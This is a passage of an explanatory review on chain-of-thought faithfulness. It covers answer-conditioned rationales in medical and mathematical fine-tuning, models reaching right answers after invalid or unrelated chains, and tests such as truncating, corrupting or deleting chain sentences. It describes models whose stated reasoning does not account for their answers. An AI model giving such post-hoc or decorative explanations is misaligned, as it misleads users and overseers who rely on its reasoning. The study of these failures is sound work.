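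On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the student trained on answer-blind rationales scored 95.1%, about the same as the model before fine-tuning (95.2%). The student trained on answer-conditioned rationales scored 78.9%. This 16.2-point gap is an average over three training runs, which differed by only about a point. The gap was zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems and reached 27.2 points on AIME, a harder contest. The answer-conditioned rationales were shorter, but length wasn't the cause, because a student trained on answer-blind rationales cut to the same length still scored 95.0%.

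Lee and colleagues then left the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. When they told the generator to derive the solution first and reveal the answer at the end, the student scored 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. So showing the generator the answer lowers the student's score by about a point, and most of the drop comes from asking the generator to argue towards that answer. If the same holds for people, specialists who already know a diagnosis could still write useful rationales by setting out the evidence in the order it narrowed down the possibilities.

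The damage is visible in how early the rationales state the answer. Lee and colleagues call a rationale answer-first if the correct answer appears within its first 20%. This was true of 47.4% of the answer-conditioned rationales, 36.0% of those written under the derive-first instruction and 26.6% of the answer-blind ones. The student trained on answer-conditioned rationales also learned to state answers early. On MATH-500, where no prompt contains the answer, it stated its eventual answer early in 48.7% of its chains, compared with 36.5% for the other student. On problems that both students and the original model solved, the gap was 9.4 points. Part of this gap comes from longer chains, since 20% of a longer chain is more text. When the cutoff was a fixed number of characters instead, the gap was between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

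A student that states an answer before working it out is guessing, and the rest of its reasoning may then justify the guess. Lee and colleagues trained a student on only the 438 answer-first rationales, and it scored 64.2%. When they deleted the line that first states the answer from each rationale, typically 1.4% of the text, a student trained on the shortened versions scored 88.8%. A student trained on answer-blind rationales for the same problems scored 94.0%. Each score comes from a single training run, but a gain of about 25 points from deleting one line per rationale is hard to attribute to chance.

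The penalty ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models that each learned from their own rationales, and it was larger where the hint had made early answers more common. It also appeared when the rationales came from an unrelated model, and in programming, where every retained solution had passed its tests.

Lee and colleagues also imitated *STaR* by giving hints only for the problems the model had failed. Adding these rationales lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2%, whereas the same step had helped GPT-J. The models' initial accuracy may explain the difference. GPT-J answered only 36.6% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly before training, so it had much to learn from the questions it could solve only with hints, while Qwen3-8B had little left to gain on MATH-500.

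On two multiple-choice tests, Lee and colleagues found no penalty. The answer-blind student scored 54.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the answer-conditioned student scored 54.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 37.6% and 40.2%. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that choosing an option takes little derivation, which seems doubtful for GPQA-Diamond, where many questions need a calculation. A simpler reason may be that both students had trained only on mathematics. The result shows that the damage didn't spread from mathematics to multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show what happens when the answer-conditioned rationales are about choosing between options, as they are in most diagnosis datasets.

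### Predicting dementia

Su and colleagues trained models on such a choice, whether a person will develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. They took health histories from UK Biobank, a large British research database. A history typically contains about 15 entries, such as a past stroke or a high body mass index, each with the person's age at the time. To produce the training rationales, they gave GPT-5.4 each history with the correct outcome and asked for a plausible medical explanation of that outcome. They trained two open student models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to write the outcome alone, a free-form paragraph followed by the outcome, or three reasoning steps followed by the outcome.

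The main measure was ROC-AUC, another name for the AUROC used to evaluate KAMELEON. It is the probability that a person who developed dementia has a higher risk score than one who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so the measure doesn't require a cut-off for "high risk".

Across 504 configurations, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.734 for labels alone, 0.604 for free rationales first and 0.592 for stepwise rationales first. The configurations are not independent, because they come from 72 fine-tuned models, each run under seven text-generation settings. The p-values of around $10^{-50}$ that Su and colleagues report therefore overstate the evidence. But the gap is still large. The best model that wrote a rationale first reached 0.698, below the median of 0.755 for labels alone. Ten times as much training data raised the label-only mean from 0.707 to 0.771, but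 it raised the free-rationale mean by only 0.030 and the stepwise mean hardly at all.

A clinical expert's review of a sample suggests that poor rationales were not the problem. Average ratings for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record were between 7.0 and 8.7, apparently out of ten. Su and colleagues also put five worked examples with rationales into the prompts of models they had not fine-tuned. This raised mean ROC-AUC to 0.648, from 0.563 when they only asked for step-by-step reasoning. They take this as evidence that the rationales contain useful information, but they did not test the same five histories with outcomes and no rationales, which might have helped just as much.

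The order of the text made the biggest difference. Su and colleagues moved the same free rationales behind the label and retrained both models under fixed settings:

| Training target | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Their explanation is that in training the label follows a rationale whose writer knew the outcome, whereas at inference it follows the model's own chain, which may argue for the wrong outcome. Suppose 30% of the chains do so, and the answer follows the chain 95% of the time. The model is right when it follows a good chain or departs from a bad one:

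$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.68.$$

If the model could have predicted 80% of outcomes correctly from the history alone, writing the chain first lowers its accuracy by 12 percentage points, to 68%. Making the answer follow the chain every time would raise accuracy only to 70%. So an answer can be less accurate because it depends heavily on its stated reasons, even though we want that dependence if the reasons are to explain the answer.

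The scoring method alone does not explain the free-rationale models' worse results, because their yes-or-no predictions also got worse. Su and colleagues computed each risk score from the probabilities of the two labels after the chain. A chain that strongly favors one outcome would push the score close to 0 or 1, so many people would tie and the finer ranking would be lost. That could lower ROC-AUC without affecting the yes-or-no predictions. But among the 853 people in the test, the best free-rationale model made 198 errors, against 124 for the best label-only model. The error counts imply that 189 of the 853 developed dementia, so answering "no" for everyone would have produced fewer errors than the free-rationale model.

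Models trained with the label before a long rationale did well, even though the label had the same tiny share of the loss as when it came last. That small share is therefore not enough to explain the worse results with the rationale first, either.

A third possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that any reasoning chain a model of this size writes before such a prediction would mislead it, even if the training rationales came from a writer who didn't know the outcome. Su and colleagues had no answer-blind rationales to compare, so their experiment shows that order matters but not that answer-conditioning is the reason. Lee and colleagues did isolate answer-conditioning, but in mathematics, where a problem determines its answer in a way that 15 entries in a record don't determine a dementia diagnosis five years ahead.

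The content of the rationales probably contributes as well. Explaining a known outcome takes only facts that fit it, and these may fit the opposite outcome equally well. The free-rationale model missed 42 future patients whom the label-only model caught, and its reason was that their records contained no dementia code. But no record in the dataset contains one, because Su and colleagues cut off every future patient's history at least a year before the first such code, and the comparison group had none. An expert would rightly accept the absence of a code as accurate and relevant, but it does not distinguish future patients from the rest.

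### A case where known answers helped

Answer-conditioned rationales can also raise accuracy. Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Locate*, trained models to compare several medical images and draw a box around a structure or a change, such as a new nodule in the lung. To produce the rationales, they gave a much larger model the images, the question and the correct box, and instructed it to explain the box but "behave as if you do not know the answer yet". They also instructed it to include one or two self-questions or corrections, which is why the dataset contains moments of doubt. A medical expert accepted 98.25% of a sample of 2,000 rationales.

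Dukre and colleagues chose this method because a writer who didn't know the correct box might argue fluently for the wrong region. Filtering unaided attempts could have prevented that, but would probably have meant discarding many of them. None of the models they tested without task-specific training averaged above 21% overlap, measured as the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area the two cover.

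Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.4 when trained on boxes alone and 75.0 when trained on rationales followed by boxes. With rationales, it scored about 15 points higher on each of the two change-detection tasks and 2 to 3 points lower on three of the other six tasks. The gains may be inflated, because their box-only model scored about 67 on both change-detection tasks, while an earlier model also trained without rationales scored above 83.

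Dukre and colleagues tested whether the trained model used its chains. Making it answer immediately lowered its score from 75.0 to 72.0. When they instead replaced each chain with a rationale from a different task, the score fell to 62.8. The boxes therefore depend on the text before them, but an irrelevant rationale is also a strange input that could confuse the model even if it normally ignores its chains.

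One of the change tasks, in which the two images are not aligned, gave a different result. Training on rationales raised the score from 66.6 to 81.3. The trained model still scored 80.9 when it had to answer immediately and 80.2 when it was given an irrelevant rationale. If the comparison with the box-only model is sound, the model learned something from the rationales in its training data, but the chains it writes at inference hardly affect where it draws the box, however plausible they seem to a radiologist.

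### What an inspector could find

The prompts that Su and colleagues and Dukre and colleagues published show plainly that the writer had the answer. This is harder to tell from the finished records, because *STaR* removes the hint, Su and colleagues told the writer not to state the label, and Dukre and colleagues told it not to mention that it had the box. A developer who wants others to be able to check a rationale's origin has to keep the prompt that produced it.

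An inspector who doesn't have the prompts can still look for answers that appear early in the rationales. If a dataset contains equal numbers of Lee and colleagues' two kinds of rationale, an answer-first rationale has a 64% chance of being answer-conditioned, since $47.4 / (47.4 + 26.6) = 0.64$. Counting only answers within the first 5% of the text raises this to 76%. That is weak evidence about a single rationale, but a high rate of early answers across thousands would be a clear warning. This check doesn't work on rationales like those of Su and colleagues, which never state the label.

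Deleting the rationales that give the answer first helps only partly. Lee and colleagues trained a student on the 497 remaining answer-conditioned rationales, which gave the answer later or not at all, and it still scored 8.6 points below a student trained on answer-blind rationales for the same problems.

Checking final answers can't detect any of this, because a writer who has the answer will nearly always end with it. The check may also remove useful training data. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 collected attempts scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 43.3% for a model trained on only the 421 correct attempts. The difference is two problems out of 30, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, so this is only weak evidence that failed attempts are useful.

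Expert review has a different weakness, because experts judge whether a rationale is accurate and fits the patient, and a competent writer can often manage both for either outcome. A more revealing test would be to have the same writer also argue for the opposite outcome, then ask an expert who doesn't know the outcome to pick the rationale that matches what happened. If experts did no better than chance, the rationales would be persuasive only because their writer had the label.

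## Training on valid, swapped and scrambled reasoning

A program can check each step of the reasoning in school arithmetic and maze problems. No program can do this for a medical rationale, though an expert can judge whether it sounds right. With arithmetic and mazes, researchers can therefore train a model on reasoning that is valid throughout, or on reasoning they have deliberately corrupted, and then check every line the model writes. If fine-tuning on good reasons makes a model reach its answers by good reasoning (the hospital's premise 3), it should do so on these tasks when every training step is valid.

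### Organs in a salt marsh

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems that Ye and colleagues built to study how language models reason. One of its problems goes roughly like this: Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut). A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. An estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

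All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Glands and ilea together make 39 organs per manatee, which becomes 16. The marsh therefore has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14. The solution doesn't use the walruses. It computes five quantities in five operations, and the number of operations measures the problem's difficulty.

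The generator records which quantities each quantity depends on, so a program can check a model's chain against the problem. The program checks that every name is defined before it is used, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct and that the last step gives the quantity in the question. It would reject a chain that added the ilea to the manatees instead of to the glands, even though both numbers are 21. It doesn't check how a step combines its quantities, so a chain that passes can occasionally end in a wrong answer.

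Puduppully and colleagues trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. In the standard version, every training problem had a valid solution with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in training.

### Right answers after invalid steps

At 15 operations, the model trained on valid solutions answered 98.8% of problems correctly, and 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid chain. At 20 operations, accuracy was 83.3% and the invalid share was 7.5%. At 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers (750 of 2,376) came with an invalid chain. Accuracy on the hardest problems varied by about ten percentage points between two training runs, but the invalid share was 32% in both. Training for twice as long lowered the invalid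 share only to 29%.

Very little of the drop is explained by longer chains having more steps that can go wrong. Counting both right and wrong answers, 98.8% of chains were valid at 15 operations and 42% at 23. If the risk of error per operation had stayed the same, about 98% would have been valid at 23.

Slightly over half of the 750 invalid chains contained no error that a reader could find without going back to the problem. Their arithmetic was right and their symbols were defined, but they used a wrong quantity somewhere. The answer was usually still correct by luck. In 234 cases the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error's effect. Zeros are common in iGSM, where about 15% of all answers are zero, so fewer mistakes may leave the answer correct in real problems. Most of the other invalid chains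 could not be parsed, sometimes for trivial reasons. In one, the model wrote a capital U for a quantity it had named with a small u.

A chain that passes the check is still good evidence for its answer. At 23 operations, 94% of valid chains led to the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. However, inferring sound reasoning from a right answer becomes unreliable. The hospital makes this inference when it trusts the model's paragraphs because the model's diagnoses score well on a test set.

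### Brevity learned from the data

Models trained on iGSM leave out irrelevant quantities, such as the walruses. Ye and colleagues took this as evidence that the models work out in advance which quantities they need, but the training solutions leave out irrelevant quantities too. To test whether the models had simply learned this from those solutions, Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions that computed every quantity, needed or not. At 15 operations, 40% of this model's chains had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the standard model. Even the 40% is little evidence that the model selects quantities, because 38% of those problems contained nothing to leave out.

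In a second test, Puduppully and colleagues gave the standard model the same problem texts but asked about a different quantity. In training, the question always concerns the quantity at the end of the whole calculation, so a model that always works toward that quantity looks as if it is selecting the steps the question requires. In the salt marsh problem, the new question could ask only for a manatee's salivary glands, which makes the two organ totals unnecessary. Among correctly answered problems with 20 operations, the share of chains with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities belonged to the calculation for the original question.

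Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality "fails" when the question changes, which seems too strong. More than 90% of the chains still had no unnecessary steps, so the model mostly adapted to a kind of question it had never seen. But the test shows that the model appeared selective partly because it habitually headed for the usual endpoint. A medical model might similarly write short, focused paragraphs because its specialists did, whether or not it has weighed the facts it leaves out.

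### Solutions from the wrong problem

Puduppully and colleagues also damaged the training solutions while keeping every final answer correct. In one version, each problem came with the solution to an unrelated problem. In another, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each solution. They also trained a model on answers alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
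|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Fully scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None (answer only) | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped solutions answered 82% of problems correctly within the training range, but none of its reasoning chains were valid. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three fluent lines about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, then gave the right answer, 11. The model cannot have based that answer on its chain in any ordinary sense.

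The model trained on answers alone scored 88%, compared with 82% for the swapped model, so the swapped chains did not help and may have lowered accuracy. Almost half of the test problems needed four operations or fewer, and the swapped model solved nearly all of those. On problems with 15 operations, it was right 20% of the time, little better than always answering zero. It seems to have solved the short problems internally, without relying on the chain it wrote.

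Scrambling 10% of the sentences did no measurable damage, even on the hardest problems, and again no chain passed the check. Because the scrambling always extends to the end of a sentence, it affected 21% of the tokens. The program rejects any chain that contains a scrambled block, even though the rest of each chain was ordinary reasoning. The model may also have been able to use the scrambled text. In one example from the 30% version, two readable steps took the values 13 and 22 from a scrambled block, and both were correct. The problem states the 22, but the model had to work out the 13, and it could evidently retrieve it from text that no person could follow.

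### Mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran a similar experiment with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They solved each maze with A*, a standard search algorithm that at each step explores the candidate cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. They logged each time A* added a cell to its list of candidates or finished with one. They then trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to write such a log followed by a path. A second program replayed the models' logs and flagged any step that A* could not have taken.

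On mazes without loops, a model trained on valid logs found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid log. A model trained on logs swapped between mazes reached 83.3% accuracy but produced no valid logs, and one trained on paths alone reached 10.0%. The gap between swapped and valid logs was larger for models trained on cave-like mazes with loops, where accuracy was 89.1% with swapped logs and 56.2% with valid ones. Swapped logs again led to higher accuracy in a second pair of models with different starting parameters.

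So in mazes, unlike in arithmetic, training on irrelevant reasoning worked far better than training on none. Models trained on a mixture of valid and swapped logs did worse than models trained on either kind alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training text rather than from its meaning. Alternatively, swapped logs may help because each one is a coherent search of another maze. A model trained from scratch could learn from them which cells are neighbours and how distances add up, and use this to find paths.

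An experiment in the paper's appendix fits this second explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on a large body of text, on loop-free mazes. It reached 99.7% with paths alone, 100% with valid logs and 98.0% with swapped logs. On an unfamiliar type of maze with long corridors, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. For this model, swapped logs were no better than no logs, while valid logs helped a lot on the unfamiliar mazes. The paper describes these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but the two sets of results conflict on the value of valid reasoning.

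The results from the small models do match those of the arithmetic experiment on harder problems. In a test that grouped mazes by the length of the A* log, the share of correct paths with a valid log fell from 88% within the training range to 52% on the longest problems. The length of a model's log wasn't a good guide to difficulty either. It rose with the length of the real search on familiar mazes but was unrelated to it on cave-like mazes.

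Valmeekam and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning. For the cave model trained on valid logs, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows that the model solved 46% of mazes with a valid log before and 39% after. Most of the fall in the valid share therefore came from newly solved mazes with invalid logs. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower the valid share. The model trained on loop-free mazes also became more accurate, but its logs stayed about 98% valid.

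### Wrong facts and right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, used questions about short texts, which are closer to what a clinician reads than mazes and manatees are. In one example, a list gives a man's employers with dates, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at a certain university. The training rationale states the relation in time ("during") and quotes the relevant fact. For a second training set, the researchers inserted a wrong relation and wrong facts but kept the right answer.

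The best kind of training data varied by dataset and model. On the questions about dates, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on wrong rationales, 52.9% after correct ones and 60.3% after answers alone. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, correct rationales did best, with 26.3% against 20.3% for wrong ones and 3.4% for answers alone. On a set of simple reading puzzles, answers alone did best. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 79.3% on the date questions after wrong rationales, 82.0% after correct ones and 82.9% after answers alone.

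Training on correct rationales didn't reliably produce correct reasoning chains. On the reading puzzles, both small models gave the right answer 94% of the time but named the right facts only 25% of the time. On the search-engine questions, models trained to cite wrong facts cited the right ones more often than models trained to cite the right ones. Either the scoring was lenient or the "wrong" rationales contained much of the right information, and both possibilities weaken the comparison.

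Bhambri and colleagues also tested how readers judged different kinds of rationale. They showed each of 100 people one of four kinds: the long, meandering chains of DeepSeek-R1 (an openly available reasoning model), summaries of those chains, explanations of them written afterwards, or the short rule-built rationales. Readers rated, on a five-point scale, whether the text helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The R1 chains scored 3.31 and the rule-built rationales 4.86. Readers also found the R1 chains much more tiring and frustrating.

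The ranking was nearly reversed when the reasoning was used as training material. R1 chains gave the highest accuracy in all but one student model, and the rule-built rationales gave the lowest. A developer who chooses supervision that people find clear may therefore get a less accurate model. Bhambri and colleagues recommend separating the text that trains the model from the text that users see. But by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, the human ratings measure only plausibility, even when the quality being rated is labelled "faithfulness".

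### Flawed solutions by a competent teacher

Swapped and rule-built rationales are artificial. In ordinary distillation, flawed reasoning comes from the teacher's failed attempts, which developers usually discard. For *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then fine-tuned separate students on the 22,222 attempts with a right final answer and the 25,778 with a wrong one.

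On five mathematics tests, student models trained only on wrong attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones, and kept 94.7% of the improvement over the untrained model. Qwen3-4B-Base's average rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with right attempts and to 43.2% with wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with wrong attempts, scoring 26.7% compared with 29.2% with right ones. Students trained on wrong attempts also improved on the same problems whose wrong answers they had been trained to write. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and that the particular facts matter less.

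"Wrong" here means only that the final answer was wrong. One example from Yu and colleagues is a long product of fractions in which nearly everything cancels. The flawed attempt cancels the terms correctly but starts counting at 2 instead of 1, and so gets 503/2 instead of 502. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong attempts are nearly right, so the result applies to small slips and not to reasoning that makes no sense. The two sets also contain different mixtures of problems, since a teacher fails more often on hard ones. If models learn more from hard problems, that could have offset some of the harm from the errors.

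How closely the training text matches the student's own style may also matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong answers can improve mathematical reasoning more than correct solutions written by people. It attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the student would have produced anyway. If this holds for medicine, the hospital's carefully checked specialist rationales could be worse training material than a model's flawed ones.

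### Should anyone read the chain as thought?

Because of results like these, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers should stop describing the text before an answer as reasoning or thinking. They say this text need not have a meaning people can interpret, and that when it does, the reason may be that similar text appeared in the training data. In their view, the text works like an addition to the prompt. Training teaches the model to produce extra text that makes a right answer to a given task more likely, whether or not that text makes sense to a person.

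DeepSeek's own training offers some support. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains. Kambhampati and colleagues report that its accuracy fell when the developers trained it further on carefully chosen English text to make the chains readable. The paper also describes an experiment with people who could not check the model's answers. Seeing a chain or a summary of one made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want users to base their trust on independent checks of the answer. This advice is reasonable for a maze, where anyone can follow the path, but harder to apply to a diagnosis that only time or a biopsy will confirm.

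Kambhampati and colleagues make a weaker argument about the "aha moment" that DeepSeek had highlighted, in which R1 wrote "aha" and changed its approach. They argue that a person's "aha" marks a sudden change of internal state, whereas the model's next step differs from the previous one only by one more token in its input. But the network's internal values change as it processes each token, and it might produce "aha" because those values represent an error in the text so far. Finding out would take experiments on the network, and Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly leave the question open. Kambhampati is also an author of the iGSM, maze and question-answering papers, so most of the evidence here comes from one research group and its collaborators.

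The iGSM results are the best evidence against the strong version of their position. At 20 operations, the model trained on valid solutions was right 83% of the time, while the models trained on swapped solutions or on answers alone were right less than 19% of the time. Scrambling 30% of the sentences cut the 83% roughly in half. The swapped solutions were as consistent as the valid ones, so they should have worked as well if the chain were just a consistent pattern to fit. The model trained on valid solutions full of unnecessary steps still scored 75% at 20 operations and 69% at 23, so brevity doesn't explain the difference either.

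The likely reason is that a language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform before it produces the next token. The model can solve a short problem within that limit while writing about canned peas, but for a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. A solution to a different problem can't supply those results. Puduppully and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their results differ from those of the maze experiments, where the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but did not necessarily need a longer calculation.

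So content does matter when the task is hard, but this doesn't restore the hospital's argument. The model trained on partly scrambled solutions retrieved correct values from jumbled text, so a model can use text to calculate even when a reader can't follow it. The model's chains were also wrong most often on the hardest iGSM problems, where it most needed them.

### From small models to large ones

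A model with 124 million parameters that has only seen iGSM problems is a poor guide to how a medical model with billions of parameters, trained on years of human writing, would behave. Puduppully and colleagues say their figures don't carry over directly to the most capable systems, so there is no reason to expect that 31.6% of a large model's correct answers would follow invalid chains. But the small model's results are enough to refute the general claim that valid supervision guarantees valid reasoning behind correct answers. It didn't do so here, even though the problems were artificial, the format never varied and nothing rewarded the model for hiding anything.

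Some effects probably depend on training from scratch, since the benefit of swapped maze logs disappeared in the pretrained Qwen3-8B. However, validity still declined on unfamiliar problems. After training on valid logs, every correct path that Qwen3-8B found in familiar mazes came with a valid log. In one type of cave-like maze, it found a correct path 53% of the time, but only 34% of those paths came with a valid log. Qwen3-8B is about 65 times the size of the iGSM models, so scale and general training did not remove the problem, at least at that size.

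None of these experiments directly measured whether a particular answer depended on its chain. When an iGSM model uses the wrong quantity and a zero later cancels the mistake, the model may still have followed its own chain exactly, in which case the invalid chain caused the answer. Determining whether it did requires editing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes.

A diagnosis is also hard to place on the scale from 1 operation to 23. Recognising an embolism from a swollen calf, a fast pulse and a long flight may take so few dependent steps that a model could answer correctly after writing almost anything. The hospital could investigate by fine-tuning a second copy of its model on the same 10,000 records with the rationales swapped between patients, and a third on the diagnoses alone. If all three did equally well on new patients, the hospital would have no evidence that the medical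 content of the rationales had improved the diagnoses.

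## Testing whether a chain of thought accounts for the answer

Several tests cut or edit a chain of thought to see whether the answer changes, and one checks whether the chain mentions a known cause of the answer. All of them work on the finished model, and most require only the ability to send it text. In what follows, $x$ is the question, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ is a chain of $n$ sentences, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer the model gives after the whole chain.

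### Cutting and corrupting the chain

The simplest test cuts the chain short. The tester keeps the first $k$ sentences, makes the model answer at once and records the result as $\hat{y}_k$. Across many chains, the matching rate

$$m_k = \Pr(\hat{y}_k = \hat{y})$$

is the share of answers that stay the same after the cut. If $m_0$ is already high, the model would mostly have given the same answers with no chain at all.

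In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They summarised the results for each set by the area over the curve of $m_k$, which is 0 if no cut changes an answer. On easy school science questions, the area was 0.02, and the model scored 96% with or without a chain. On algebra word problems, the area was 0.44, and the chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. But a chain can change answers without improving them. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the area was 0.26, the second highest, while accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

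An unchanged answer shows that the model could reach it without the missing sentences, perhaps because it finished the calculation internally. It doesn't show that those sentences misdescribe how the model would have reached the answer with them. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning may be faithful even if it comes after the answer is settled, and may be unfaithful even if it affects the answer.

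In their second test, another language model rewrites one sentence of the chain to include a mistake. The assistant then continues from the altered sentence $c_i'$ and answers again, and the tester measures how often the new answer differs from $\hat{y}$. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the 24% in the chain was changed to 20%, the assistant used the altered figure to get 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model that reads its chain carefully may notice and correct the mistake.

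Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains with dots. This did not improve accuracy, so for that model the benefit of a chain did not come from the extra computing time alone. Rewording the chains made little difference, which suggests that the benefit did not come from a code hidden in the wording either. Larger models' answers mostly depended less on the chain, probably because those models needed it less.

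### Asking for an answer before the chain

Another test makes the model answer first, then lets it write a chain and answer again. Over $N$ questions, the change rate is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_0^{(j)} \neq \hat{y}^{(j)}\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, also recorded the probability of the final answer after each step. If the probability is high from the start and stays there, the chain probably did little to produce the answer. If it climbs, the chain probably helped.

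A high change rate can also occur because the model's immediate answers are guesses. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will change its answer about 75% of the time once it has worked the problem out. Some models always write a chain in training, so their immediate answers may be little better than guesses. A low rate is ambiguous too, since a model can consider the alternatives and return to its first choice.

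Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can try to predict its answer from them instead of making it answer early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a linear formula to predict the final answer from the activations at the last token before the chain of thought. They tested five small instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On three kinds, the AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 15 model-question pairs. On logical deduction, where the chain of thought improved accuracy most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

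Cox and colleagues then pushed the model's internal values in the direction that predicts "yes". Answers flipped, and the chains of thought changed to match. In one case the model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This shows that the direction affects the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the answer was settled before the chain began, because they kept pushing at every token of the chain.

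Their most useful result is that two tests on the same models disagreed. Replacing the chain with dots flipped at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Substituting a chain that argued for the wrong answer flipped more than half of the answers to questions about anachronisms, in every model. A bad chain could therefore mislead models that were able to answer without one. Whether a model needs its chain and whether a bad chain can mislead it are separate questions, but researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for both.

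### Deleting one sentence at a time

Tests on whole chains don't show which sentences mattered. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete each sentence in turn, and also show the model each sentence alone with the question. Let $\hat{y}_{-i}$ be the answer without sentence $i$, and $\hat{y}_{i}^{\text{alone}}$ the answer with only that sentence. Then

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{-i} \neq \hat{y}], \qquad \text{Suf} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{i}^{\text{alone}} = \hat{y}],$$

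and the overall score is $\text{Nec} \times (1 - \text{Suf})$. If two deletions out of six change the answer and one sentence out of six is enough by itself, the score is $0.33 \times 0.83 = 0.28$.

On school mathematics, deleting a sentence from the chain of thought changed the answer 8.8% of the time for GPT-5.4, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty call a model's reasoning "decorative" when deletions rarely change the answer and the chain doesn't improve accuracy either.

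Repetition can produce a low necessity score even if no step is decorative. If a chain states an intermediate result twice, deleting either sentence leaves the other, so neither counts as necessary. Two complete routes to the answer are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because no single deletion can block both. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with $k$ independent routes has a necessity of at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on film reviews would imply an absurd 1,000 routes. But that formula sets only an upper limit on $k$, so a score of 0.1% is also consistent with two routes.

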